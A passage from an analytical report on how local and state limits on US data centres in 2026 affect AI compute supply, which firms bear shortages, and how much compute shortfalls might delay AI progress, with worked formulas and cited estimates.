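| 0.55, the middle of Goldman's range | 10.5 GW | 4.2 GW | 1.0 GW |

The formula leaves out time, which matters a good deal in the early years. If every rebuilt project in the example opens one year late, AI companies and other users go without 9.1 GW for a year. The permanent loss of 2.3 GW takes four years to deprive them of as much computing. For slowing AI by a year or two, how long relocation takes therefore matters more than how many projects are never rebuilt. Morgan Stanley estimated in November that about 5 GW of American capacity could be delayed in this way, opening in 2029, a year later than planned, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026).

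### Where blocked projects went

Measuring r would require following each blocked project to its next site. Bernstein's stranded total does not separate projects that were abandoned from projects that moved, as Live in the Future acknowledges, so the evidence consists of individual cases.

Elon Musk's company xAI moved its Memphis project across the state line and is building a $20 billion data centre in Mississippi. AI Now Institute objects that the same people still breathe the same air and drink the same water. The move also changed computing capacity very little, so r looks close to 1 in this case. But xAI already had data centres in Memphis and was expanding fast, so it might eventually have built on both sides of the line. If so, Memphis's resistance did remove some capacity, even though the Mississippi project went ahead.

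It is harder to tell how much capacity was removed when Prince William Digital Gateway, in Virginia, was cancelled. The developer QTS planned data centres on 2,100 acres beside the Manassas battlefield and abandoned the project in early July 2026 after local protests and legal challenges, according to S&P Global. Live in the Future values the project at $100 billion, which would buy about 2.6 GW of computer power at Epoch AI's figure for the price per gigawatt, including servers. A company of this size can enlarge another project instead of moving the cancelled one. QTS has also paid 96 households in Pennsylvania more than $500 million for land. Outsiders can't tell from planning records whether the Pennsylvania land replaces the Manassas site or QTS would have built on both.

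Several cities abroad restricted data centres years earlier, mostly because they were short of land or power. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and began again in 2022 with a competition for a small amount of capacity. Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Johor had few data centres in 2019, but within about five years it became one of Asia's fastest-growing markets. Cheap land and the AI boom would have drawn some developers there anyway, so Johor's growth overstates how much capacity Singapore displaced. Even so, Singapore's restrictions probably did not reduce the region's total capacity.

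Amsterdam and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer froze new data centres for about a year in 2019, then allowed growth within chosen zones and power limits. In 2022 the Dutch government restricted the largest data centres nationwide, except in two northern locations. The national rule steered large projects north without barring them from the country.

Dublin's limit was slow to take effect. Ireland's grid operator, EirGrid, largely stopped offering new connections around the capital from about 2022. Yet data centres' share of the country's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to Ireland's Central Statistics Office, as operators kept filling sites they already had contracts for. American limits that exempt current projects will probably have a similar lag. Frankfurt confined new data centres to designated zones in 2022, but developers there also wait three to four years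 for a grid connection, according to Bernstein, so it is difficult to tell what effect the zoning alone has had.

Critics of moratoriums generalise from cases like these. Schrager writes in *Expect More Data Center Moratoriums* that "If one state doesn't build data centers, another will", and Depp argues that demand for computing persists after a government prohibits a data centre, so it is built elsewhere. This argument is convincing when one state or city acts alone, but less so when hundreds of places act in the same year, because a developer who leaves one county needs another that has land and power and will approve the project. In contrast to Schrager, Fortune (2026) argues that a thousand local objections, each reasonable, add up to "a national constraint". Leaving the country would not always help either. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026)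 finds moratoriums in numerous jurisdictions around the world.

If the critics are right about limits in single places and Fortune is right about limits in many, then r falls as B rises, and losses grow faster than the tallies of blocked capacity. For example, if blocked capacity doubles to 76 GW and developers, with fewer places left to go, rebuild only half of their real projects, the loss is 11.4 GW with p still at 0.3. That is five times the earlier figure. The votes of November 2026 matter because they could close off states where many displaced projects would otherwise have gone. Texas had 23% of the North American pipeline in April, Georgia 8% and Ohio 6%. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate by the analytics firm Orennia that the elections put 191 GW of planned capacity at new risk, mostly in those three states. That figure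 measures exposure to possible new rules, so it would be a mistake to use it as B before any government has blocked anything.

### Are sites what developers lack most?

Refusing a data centre may not reduce total computing power, even if the project doesn't move elsewhere. A data centre needs a permitted site, electricity, electrical equipment and chips, and the scarcest of these limits how much capacity can open. Suppose developers have permits for 25 GW in one year, power for 18 GW and chips for 22 GW. They open 18 GW. If towns withdraw permits for 5 GW, developers still have permits for 20 GW, so they still open 18 GW if the power can reach the remaining sites.

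Scarce equipment also raises r. A transformer that would have gone to a blocked site goes to another, perhaps a competitor's, so total capacity barely changes even if the blocked developer gives up. This could apply to many projects. Futurism reports that batteries, transformers and circuit breakers make up less than 10% of a data centre's cost but are delaying construction, and that developers had started only 6.3 GW of the 21.5 GW they had announced for 2027. Bernstein puts the wait for high-voltage transformers and switchgear at 80 to 100 weeks.

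A shortage of sites with power seems to be more of an obstacle than a shortage of chips. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, made one forecast from the data centres it thinks developers will build and another from expected deliveries of AI chips. The chip-based forecast is 42 GW higher for 2030, according to Utility Dive. BloombergNEF explains that companies will either buy fewer chips than it models or have to build data centres at an unprecedented rate. Morgan Stanley concluded that more than half of the AI servers sold between 2026 and 2028 might have no power supply, according to a Financial Times report relayed by 观察者网. The 2026 memory chip shortage could narrow that gap by limiting server production, in which case blocking sites would remove less computing capacity than the forecasts imply.

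Electricity is most likely the scarcest input. Bernstein calls power availability, "not capital", the main factor holding back new sites. Grid problems slowed developers before most of the local limits existed. In the last quarter of 2025, developers added 25 GW to their plans, half as much as in the previous quarter, according to Wood Mackenzie figures in Munis (2026).

Developers' main way around the grid is to generate power on site, which takes about 18 months on average to set up, while a grid connection can take years. In April 2026, 4% of existing North American data-centre capacity used on-site generation, and developers planned to use it for 39% of the capacity in the pipeline. Many of these plans are as speculative as the data centres themselves. Developers have proposed 189 GW of gas plants for on-site use. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026) quotes the person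 who compiled that count as saying it was "nearly impossible" to guess which were real.

On-site generation makes local permission more important, because a gas plant needs air permits and often a pipeline. SemiAnalysis, which tracks data-centre construction, expects one site planned for Oracle to slip to 2029 because it has no gas pipeline and faces heavy regulation as a result. New York's pause covers air permits, so it obstructs on-site generation as well as the data centres themselves. Power shortages and limits on sites are partly the same problem, because a town with little influence over the grid can still make a grid shortage harder to work around.

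Bernstein's own later analysis does not support Live in the Future's claim that stranded capacity is "the single largest physical constraint on the AI buildout". Of the 387 GW that Bernstein judged not credible, it removed 198 GW because the projects were at too early a stage, 113 GW for weak tenants, 48 GW for the developer's record and only 28 GW for state regulatory risk. The 28 GW may be too low. The four figures add up to the total, so Bernstein counted each gigawatt under only one reason, and some projects removed for weak tenants may also be in states hostile to data centres. The model also scores regulatory risk at state level, so it could miss much of what counties do. Allowing for both, regulation still looks like a secondary reason why planned data centres don't get built.

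Forecasters who count sites have not cut their projections either. Despite the opposition, BloombergNEF's 2026 outlook raised its estimate of American data-centre demand in 2030 by 52%, to 118 GW.

That could change within a few years. Bernstein expects the backlog to clear after 2027 as new power comes online. Permits would then matter more, and a data centre that a county refuses today would have opened at about that time.

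## Who gets the computing power when capacity is short?

Even if nobody rebuilds a blocked project elsewhere, it is hard to tell from the megawatts it would have used who will run short of compute. Owners can fit faster chips into existing buildings, developers can move chips from one kind of work to another, and the richest companies can outbid the rest for the remaining capacity.

### From megawatts to FLOP

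The amount of training a site can do depends on its power supply and on the chips inside it:

training FLOP = (site power ÷ power per chip) × chip speed × utilisation × seconds

Power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the servers and networks around it. Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' top speed that a training run achieves, here 40%.

A 50 MW site can run about 35,700 H100s (Nvidia's leading AI chip of 2023) at 1.4 kilowatts each. Each chip can perform about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40% utilisation together they perform 1.4 × 10^19 a second. Over 90 days (7.8 million seconds), that comes to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

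Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives the figures needed to repeat the calculation for the GB200, from Nvidia's later Blackwell generation. The GB200 needs 2,090 watts and is 2.53 times as fast as an H100.

| | H100 | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip | 1.4 kW | 2.09 kW |
| Chips on a 50 MW site | 35,700 | 23,900 |
| Top speed per chip (FLOP per second) | 1.0 × 10^15 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
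| Training compute in 90 days (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 1.9 × 10^26 |

The site holds a third fewer chips if they are the newer model, but the newer chips provide 70% more computation in total. Both computation totals leave out the power used for cooling. If the 50 MW has to cover everything on the site, the totals fall by 17% to 29% at Epoch AI's usual overheads. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers could nearly double the totals, because the chips process those numbers about twice as fast.

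A site just under New York's 50 MW threshold could do 10^26 FLOP in two to four months, depending on its chips. That is about the size of a recent frontier training run, and also the point at which some laws place duties on a developer. One such site isn't enough to run a frontier company, which also needs compute for experiments and customers. OpenAI had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, 38 times as much.

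### New chips in old buildings

The best AI chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient each year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site doubles every seven months and the record for power every ten, which implies roughly 43% more compute per megawatt each year. OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025 while its power grew about 9.5-fold, so its compute per megawatt rose by about 33% a year. That rate is lower probably because OpenAI was still using older chips.

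If computing power per watt improves by 40% a year, an owner who keeps replacing chips can double a building's compute every two years without using more power. Total compute would therefore keep growing even under a complete freeze on new capacity, but much more slowly than it does now. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, and at 40% a year it would take more than three years to triple.

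Nvidia's next chip, Rubin, is entering full production. SemiAnalysis puts its speed with 8-bit numbers at about 3.5 times that of the GB200. If each Rubin chip needed twice the power of a GB200 (a guess, for illustration), a megawatt would still yield 75% more computation. Nvidia also says that its power-management system lets operators install up to 40% more chips within the same power budget, according to Pulse 2.0's *NVIDIA*, though this is the seller's own figure for the maximum gain.

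Older buildings can't always take the new chips quickly, because many lack liquid cooling. Their owners often put most of the power into a few dense racks and leave floor space empty, according to the property firm CBRE's *State of the Market* (2026). Converting a building to liquid cooling can add more than six months of delay.

A cap on megawatts favours companies that already control a building with a large power supply. They can still upgrade, but a newcomer can't build a first site above the threshold.

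### Full buildings and volatile chip prices

Data-centre space is very scarce. The property firm CBRE found that 1.4% of capacity in the main American markets was vacant in the first half of 2026, the lowest it has recorded. JLL, another property firm, reports 1% vacancy across North America for the third year running (Steele, 2026, *Data center demand exceeds expectations*). Tenants had already committed to 80% of the capacity under construction by CBRE's count and 95% by JLL's wider count. Most companies that sign a lease now are leasing space that opens in 2028.

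Local limits explain only part of this. CBRE still considers power and infrastructure delays the most decisive factors, but it now rates local approval as critical as power in choosing a site. In Northern Virginia, the largest market, land and permitting constraints slowed construction growth, and vacancy fell to 0.2%. Around New York City, asking rents for the largest blocks of space rose 19% in six months, but that was before Hochul signed the state's pause in July.

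Landlords gain from the scarcity. Steele reports that rents have risen nearly 70% since 2020 and expects landlords to charge considerably more as old leases expire.

Rental prices for the chips themselves change much faster. In spring 2026, SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rents had risen 40% and described a run on chips at cloud providers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that rents across chips had risen about 30% that year by May and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Blackwell chips rented for $4.08 an hour in April, according to *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (2026) by the investor Tunguz. By 28 November, the B200, a Blackwell chip, rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The two figures may come from different indexes,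 but that is unlikely to explain such a large rise.

By then, rental prices had dropped from their peaks. In an index of actual transactions, the newer B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October and the older H200 had fallen 16% in less than two weeks, according to *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, a Chinese report reposted by SpaceX资讯 (2026). The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes "a sudden overhang of supply". A shortage of powered sites could leave servers unsold, but it can't explain lower rents for chips that are already running. The lower rents suggest that new capacity had opened faster than demand grew, at least for a few weeks.

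AI's paying users were not short of computing power in November either. Their use of large models rose 79% from October while the average price fell 39%, according to EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026). Some of the price drop may come from customers switching to cheaper models. Still, local opposition had not removed enough capacity by then to make AI more expensive for its users.

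### Users and owners of compute

To compare companies that use different chips, Epoch AI converts each company's total into the number of H100s that would do the same work. The table gives Epoch AI's central estimates for December 2025, with shares of the estimated total of roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running worldwide.

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
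| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 4% |

Together the five used about 38%. The share depends on how quickly buyers install the chips they receive, and would be about half under Epoch AI's lower estimate of 12 million. Google DeepMind's figure is especially uncertain, ranging from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders can't see how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and its other products.

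Ownership of computing power is much more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. In a shortage, their money puts them in a strong position against other renters, but a weaker one against the companies that own the computing power.

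SpaceX shows how much an owner can gain by renting out computing power. The company, which now includes xAI, controls the Colossus data centres in Memphis. It had trouble connecting Colossus 1 to its other sites and rented it to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, according to Constantin's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (2026). Under the expanded deal, Anthropic will pay $3.1 billion a month from December 2026, once SpaceX has delivered all the promised capacity, and Google already pays $920 million a month, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). SpaceX, the smallest user of compute among the five, is thus due to collect about $4 billion a month from two of its competitors.

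That income is not secure. Anthropic executives have told analysts that the arrangement won't last beyond the middle of 2027, though Musk says Anthropic wants more. A tenant can threaten to leave only if it has somewhere else to go, so limits on new sites would strengthen SpaceX's bargaining position.

### What developers cut first

A company that gets less compute than it planned has to decide how much to cut from serving customers, running experiments and training its next model. Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute and uses half for inference, as OpenAI did in 2025. If final training runs take a tenth of the rest, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, the developer uses 50 units for inference, 45 for experiments and 5 for final runs. If it lost 10 units, it could take them all from inference or experiments and still finish its next model on schedule.

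Service to customers seems to suffer early. Tunguz blames the spring shortage for outages at Anthropic and for OpenAI's decision to cancel products. Developers can also cap each subscriber's usage, which saves compute without visibly raising prices.

AI developers can't keep cutting customers' share of computing power indefinitely, because customers pay for the research. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which the company can afford largely because its revenue has grown so fast. Research doesn't always get priority for chips, either. Research and training received a smaller share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, but accounted for most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025. The two companies made different choices in the same market, so developers may not all respond to a shortage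 in the same way.

### Masley's case that limits miss frontier training

The blogger Andy Masley thinks the limits "mostly seem to harm deployment rather than capabilities", so the burden falls mainly on users, who get less AI and find it slower and more expensive. Masley is worried about advanced AI, but has spent much of the past two years correcting claims about data centres' environmental effects.

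His reasoning is partly geographical. He believes that frontier training, where most dangerous abilities first appear, happens at "maybe a dozen" campuses. These mostly need power and empty land, so developers can build them far from angry neighbours, though Colossus in Memphis is an exception. To his knowledge, no refusal has yet affected one of these campuses. Local opposition therefore mostly changes where inference sites are built.

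Masley considers this a bad trade for safety, because models keep improving while the public has less direct experience of what they can do. But he thinks a national moratorium combined with strict export controls could be good policy. He stresses that he is unsure about the whole argument.

Epoch AI's figures suggest that frontier compute is concentrated in a few places. One Amazon campus in Indiana held about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, nearly all of them presumably for Anthropic. That was about 40% of the compute Anthropic used. The two Colossus sites held about 90% of SpaceXAI's compute. A rule that stopped one such campus from expanding could affect AI development more than data-centre bans in many villages.

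Demand for smaller sites fits his account too. CBRE expects growth to shift towards sites of 25 to 75 MW near cities, where companies will run AI for nearby users. Many size caps begin at 20, 25 or 50 MW, so they would cover many of these sites. More people also live close enough to object than at remote sites.

The weaker part of his argument is that he infers which activity loses compute from where opponents block buildings. Many chips can handle both training and inference. If a county refuses an inference site, the developer may serve those customers with chips it had meant for experiments, so research loses some compute even though no one has blocked a training campus. Final training runs are well protected because they use a small share of total compute, but most of the research that improves the next model happens in experiments.

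In late November Musk said that rents were falling for deployments of roughly 5,000 chips or fewer and rising for some tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). Large training runs need tightly connected chips, while many inference jobs can run on small, separate groups. Musk sells both kinds of capacity and has an interest in talking up prices. If he is right, the capacity in shortest supply at the end of 2026 was the kind suited to training.

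### Has anyone blocked a frontier campus?

The closest cases are projects that opponents delayed or fought but did not stop. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, residents won a vote on future tax incentives, but the vote did not cancel the campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle. In Saline Township, Michigan, the local board refused in 2025 to rezone land for another campus for the two companies, then settled after the developer sued. CBRE lists $16 billion of construction finance for that project in the first half of 2026. The Oracle site that SemiAnalysis expects to slip to 2029 is a better example of delay, but the lack of a gas pipeline contributes to that delay at least as much as local politics does.

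None of these contradicts Masley, but this is a weaker test of his claim than it looks, because nobody gets to train a frontier model at a campus that opponents block. Prince William Digital Gateway in Virginia could have had a few gigawatts of capacity, more than OpenAI had in total at the end of 2025. Its developer normally rents space to other companies, and nobody can say which of them would have used it, or for what. Opponents may therefore have already stopped a future training campus without anyone knowing.

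His claim therefore holds for existing campuses, most of which the limits exempt anyway. It is much less certain for campuses that companies would want to open in 2029 or 2030.

### Startups, universities and safety researchers

Small buyers usually pay more when capacity is short. Until late November, SpaceX charged customers with small clusters $15 to $15.50 an hour for each Blackwell chip. It then cut the price to $10 to $12, about what Anthropic and Google were already paying, 凤凰网 reports. So at the height of the shortage, a startup could pay 25% to 55% more than a large company for the same chip. The premium disappeared within weeks once supply improved, which suggests that it came from scarcity rather than the extra cost of serving small customers.

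Startups that want their own space also have a problem with credit. Data-centre owners increasingly prefer tenants with strong finances, according to CBRE, and more of them now charge for 60% to 85% of the power a tenant reserves, whether or not the tenant uses it. Steele reports that lenders charge two to three percentage points more when a project's tenant lacks a strong credit rating. On a $1 billion loan, that adds $20 million to $30 million a year. Even established businesses that need only 0.5 to 3 MW are struggling to find room.

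Some newcomers can still raise money. Investors bought $5.7 billion of high-yield bonds to fund a 430 MW campus in Indiana, leased entirely to Fluidstack, a young cloud company. Specialist AI cloud companies like Fluidstack accounted for 11% of data-centre demand in 2026, according to JLL, compared with 7% for companies that only develop AI and 59% for the biggest cloud companies. The shortage seems to be hardest on startups that need more than a few rented chips but are too small to issue bonds.

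Many university researchers already work outside data centres. The RTX 4090, a chip that Nvidia made for gaming computers, appeared in 6,557 papers in the latest count, up 9%. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) attributes its remaining use to the "academic long tail". Zoning rules don't affect researchers' desktop computers. New York also exempts data centres used mainly for education, along with the state's research consortium.

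Academics who rent chips have no such protection. A project that needs 64 H200s for a month would have cost about $358,000 at the peak and about $300,000 in late November, less than two weeks later. A company with rising revenue can absorb that difference, but a research group with a fixed grant has to run fewer experiments.

Safety researchers outside the companies face the same prices. Many of them test frontier models through paid access, so they also suffer if developers raise prices or restrict use. Safety researchers inside the companies need computing power for experiments, which is one of the two uses a developer can most easily cut. Whether safety experiments would lose more computing power than other research depends on each company's priorities, but a shortage gives managers a reason to favour work that will earn money soon, and safety research seldom does.

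### Would a shortage entrench the largest firms?

There is a fairly strong case that a shortage of capacity would favour large companies. They own most of the chips, have reserved much of the space under construction and can borrow more cheaply. Existing sites are mostly exempt from the new limits, and their owners can keep upgrading them. Restrictions could also raise energy and compliance costs, according to Axios, and a big company can spread the cost of complying over more customers. If the limits worked, they could therefore add to the concentration of power that worries Schneier and Sanders.

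A limit on total capacity could leave the two leading companies' computing power unchanged and reduce everyone else's. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million of the world's 16 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Suppose the world's total would triple in a year without limits, to 48 million, but only doubles with them, to 32 million. If the two companies still quadruple their compute, as OpenAI did in 2024 and again in 2025, they end up with 11.7 million in either case. The one-third cut in the total then leaves everyone else with 20.3 million instead of 36.3 million, a loss of 44%.

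Ownership of computing power had been growing more concentrated since 2024, before most of the limits existed, so the limits did not start the trend. The largest firms also have different interests, because a shortage entrenches owners of computing power more reliably than it entrenches the firm with the best model. OpenAI planned to have at least 10 GW in 2027, up from 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, so it depends heavily on buildings that are not yet open. Google and Microsoft own far more computing power and would recover some of their losses as developers by renting it out.

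Outbidding others also works only while others have compute to give up. If the world's total compute kept doubling each year while OpenAI's and Anthropic's kept quadrupling, their share would rise from 18% to 37% after one year and 73% after two. In the third year they would need more than the world's supply, and from then on a limit on total capacity would slow the frontier companies as well. Epoch AI expects them to run out of compute to take from others within several years even without limits, and a severe enough shortage would make that happen sooner.

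The limits adopted so far are far too mild for that. For the world's compute to double in a year instead of tripling, limits would have to block half of what companies planned to add, far more than the few weeks of construction lost in the earlier example.

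## How much would less computing power slow AI?

If a limit leaves an AI developer with fewer chips than it planned, the delay to its next models depends on what those chips would have done and on what the developer can use instead. Estimates of the delay range from a few hours to nine years, mostly because they cover cuts of very different sizes. The lowest is for a one-year ban on new data centres in one state, and the highest is for a scenario in which research compute stops growing everywhere from 2027.

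### What extra compute buys

Developers turn compute into better AI by training larger models, running more experiments and letting finished models work longer on each task.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) compares models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to estimate how much larger training runs improve ability. Models in the same family are built with the same methods, so compute explains most of the differences in ability between them. The paper measures ability by time horizon, a metric devised by the evaluation group METR. An AI system with a one-hour horizon completes half of the software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Ten times the training compute made the horizon about 2.8 times as long. This ratio fitted both families well, but two families are a small sample, and the gains were slightly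 smaller among the largest models.

Experiments improve AI methods, so a developer can reach the same ability with less compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate this gain at about 3.5-fold a year, though their data are consistent with anything from 2-fold to 37-fold.

Computing power used for inference makes a model more capable after training, because the model can reason for longer or make several attempts and keep the best. It also runs AI systems that do research. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that more compute speeds up AI development because developers can run more of these AI researchers and do more experiments in parallel.

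Postponing a single large training run seems to matter little as long as experiments continue. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that holding back a pretraining run by six weeks causes a modelled delay of only two to three days. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer, but the result still supports the earlier objection to Masley that a shortage of computing power can slow progress by limiting experiments, even while final training runs stay on schedule.

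### What can replace it

Developers with less computing power could compensate with better algorithms. If algorithms kept improving 3.5-fold a year, a developer with a fixed set of chips could, within two years, do work that would take about 12 times as many chips today. But that rate comes from a period when computing power was growing fast, and some of the improvement may depend on that growth.

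*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two changes account for 88% of efficiency gains between 2017 and 2023. Developers replaced an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which underlies today's chatbots. They also found a better way to divide compute between model size and training data. Both changes save proportionally more compute in larger training runs, so a developer confined to small runs would have gained much less from them. The 88% figure is an extrapolation and leaves out later advances such as training models to reason.

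Other improvements need much less hardware. Developers can write better instructions, tools and checking procedures for a model they already have, using only enough inference to test them. Eventually, better algorithms might also let a single machine do work that takes a data centre today. Limits on data-centre capacity can therefore slow progress but can't stop it indefinitely.

Distillation, which means training a model on the output of a more capable one, mainly helps companies that are behind, because the leading developer has no better model to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) points out that slower progress at the frontier therefore also leaves followers, including foreign ones, with weaker models to distil. The leader can still benefit by distilling its own large model into a cheaper one for customers and using the chips this saves for research.

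It is much harder to judge how far AI systems that do research could make up for missing chips. They can replace scarce human programmers, but they also run on chips, and their ideas still need testing. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumes in its AI Futures Model that a hundredfold increase in coding labour only about doubles research effort. In the model, research effort can rise at most fifteenfold without more compute for experiments, however much coding labour a company adds.

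Other researchers take seriously the possibility of a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to keep progress accelerating on existing chips. If that happens, limits on new data centres will do little to slow AI from then on. Whitfill and colleagues assume it won't happen, so their forecasts hold only until it begins.

### The effect of a 10% cut

The AI Futures Model assumes that ten times the experiment compute produces about 2.5 times the research effort. This figure draws on interviews with AI researchers and surveys, since no company has published a trial in which it cut its experiments tenfold and measured the result. If the same ratio holds for smaller changes, then:

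research effort ∝ (experiment compute)^a

10^a = 2.5, so a = log₁₀ 2.5 ≈ 0.4

Halving experiment compute leaves 0.5^0.4 = 0.76 of the research effort, so this part of progress slows by about 24%. A 10% cut slows it by about 4%.

In the earlier example of blocked projects, American data centres would be 11.4 GW short of the 118 GW that BloombergNEF expects them to need in 2030, which is also a cut of roughly 10%. If experiments lost the same share of computing power as everything else, work on algorithms would slow by 4%, or about two weeks over the year. Once developers had rebuilt all but 2.3 GW, the remaining 2% gap would delay that work by about three days a year.

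However, experiments may not lose the same share as other uses of compute. The developer in the earlier example uses 45 of its 100 units of compute for experiments. If it took a 10-unit loss entirely from those 45, it would lose about 10% of its research effort instead of 4%.

The exponent also leaves out uses of compute other than experiments. In a modified version of the AI Futures Model, cutting all research compute tenfold (for experiments, AI researchers and training) makes the late stages of AI development about six times slower than holding compute at its existing level, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. Counting only the effect on experiments, the slowdown would be 2.5 times.

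Another way to estimate the delay is to ask how long the developer would take to acquire the compute it is missing:

delay in years = log(planned compute ÷ actual compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute triples each year, a developer with 10% less than it planned is about five weeks behind, and one with 50% less is seven and a half months behind. The delay doesn't grow as long as the percentage gap stays the same. Even if AI progress depended entirely on compute, a lasting 10% shortfall would therefore delay it by about five weeks.

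### Slower growth for years

A limit that slows the growth of compute has a much larger effect, because the gap widens every year. Whitfill and colleagues assume that ability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms, and that algorithms improve through experiments, though new ideas may get harder to find. From these assumptions and the steady growth of both compute and time horizons from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to that of compute.

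METR found horizons doubled about every seven months over that period. If compute had grown half as fast, the model implies a doubling every 14 months. If the model treats human researchers as a separate input that keeps growing, progress slows by about 45% instead of 50%.

OpenAI's own spending forecasts have compute growing more slowly from about 2028. Under those forecasts, the model projects that AI will complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, this milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests, because more of the progress needed to reach a harder milestone happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to training diminish, as the slight tapering in the data might indicate, the delays get longer, and week-long tasks arrive seven years late instead of two. These forecasts date from November 2025, so the lengths of the delays are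 more useful than the dates.

The AI Futures Model can also be used to estimate what happens if research compute stops growing. With the settings of one of the group's forecasters, AI that automates coding arrives in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, it arrives in 2039, because progress from then on runs at about a quarter of the usual pace. Roughly half the usual progress comes from growth in training runs, and that half disappears. The other half comes from better algorithms, which on average improve about half as fast.

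Stopping growth in computing power at the start of 2029 delays automated coding by only about a year, to March 2031. By the time growth stops, developers have two more years' worth of chips and are close to automating coding. The next stage, from automated coding to superintelligence, slows more, taking about four years instead of one and a third.

The limits adopted so far are nowhere near strict enough to stop growth.

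### A slowdown may come anyway

Compute growth could slow even without a limit on data-centre capacity, so only the additional delay can be attributed to the limit. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. Renting a few thousand chips takes almost no time, and buying tens of thousands takes about half a year. Building a new data centre takes one to two years, and a new chip factory takes four to five. On these estimates, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2035, rather than around 2030 if its earlier growth had continued.

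Epoch AI acknowledges that builders can sometimes move much faster, as xAI did when it finished its first Colossus site in 122 days. Developers can also protect training for a year or two by giving it a larger share of their compute. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, so the slowdown had not appeared by the end of that year.

AI companies could run short of money for data centres before they run short of land. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says a company must commit to data centres one to two years before it knows how much revenue it will have to pay for them. If Anthropic bought compute expecting $1 trillion in revenue and earned $800 billion, he says, "there's no hedge on Earth" that could save it from bankruptcy (Fortune, 2026). A cautious company therefore orders less compute than it might turn out to need.

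Investors have become more cautious too. AI stocks fell before the November 2026 election, and a wider crash then wiped out some $3 trillion in value, according to MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*. They attribute the losses to doubts about revenue rather than fear of regulation. In October the research firm Gartner had estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn $3.6 trillion in related revenue. If companies build less for this reason, more of the projects that towns refuse would never have been finished anyway, and the limits themselves will cause less delay.

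### Why estimates run from hours to years

The smallest estimate, from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, is that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI by about 5 to 10 hours, or about 0.1% of a year. Masley reports this figure without giving the calculation. It assumes that nobody builds any of the blocked data centres elsewhere, so the real delay would be shorter.

The figure must depend on the state. If it is for an average state, with a fiftieth of the country's new capacity, a ban in Texas would delay AI by roughly two to five days, because Texas had 23% of the North American pipeline in April. A town's ban would usually delay it by minutes or not at all, unless a very large campus was planned there.

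A national freeze is different because no state can take the blocked projects. Some critics of the Sanders bill guess that even a full year without construction would delay frontier AI by only months. The delay formula gives a similar answer. If compute would have tripled during the year but instead grows by only 40%, as owners put better chips into existing buildings, developers end the year about eight months behind. The delay is shorter if the freeze spares buildings already under construction or if developers find ways to use their chips more efficiently.

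After a one-year freeze, growth can resume at its old rate and the delay stops getting longer. A permanent limit on national capacity would reduce growth every year, which is why the forecasts of multi-year delays all involve slower growth over a long period.

Some groups want to slow AI by restricting what companies do with the compute they have. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping the share of compute that a company can use for research that makes AI more capable. Anthropic's chief executive favours a waiting period before a company can use a new model to build the next one. The AI Futures Project has estimated the delay from both proposals, which gives some idea of how much a one-year ban in one state would slow AI.

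| Restriction | Estimated effect | Source |
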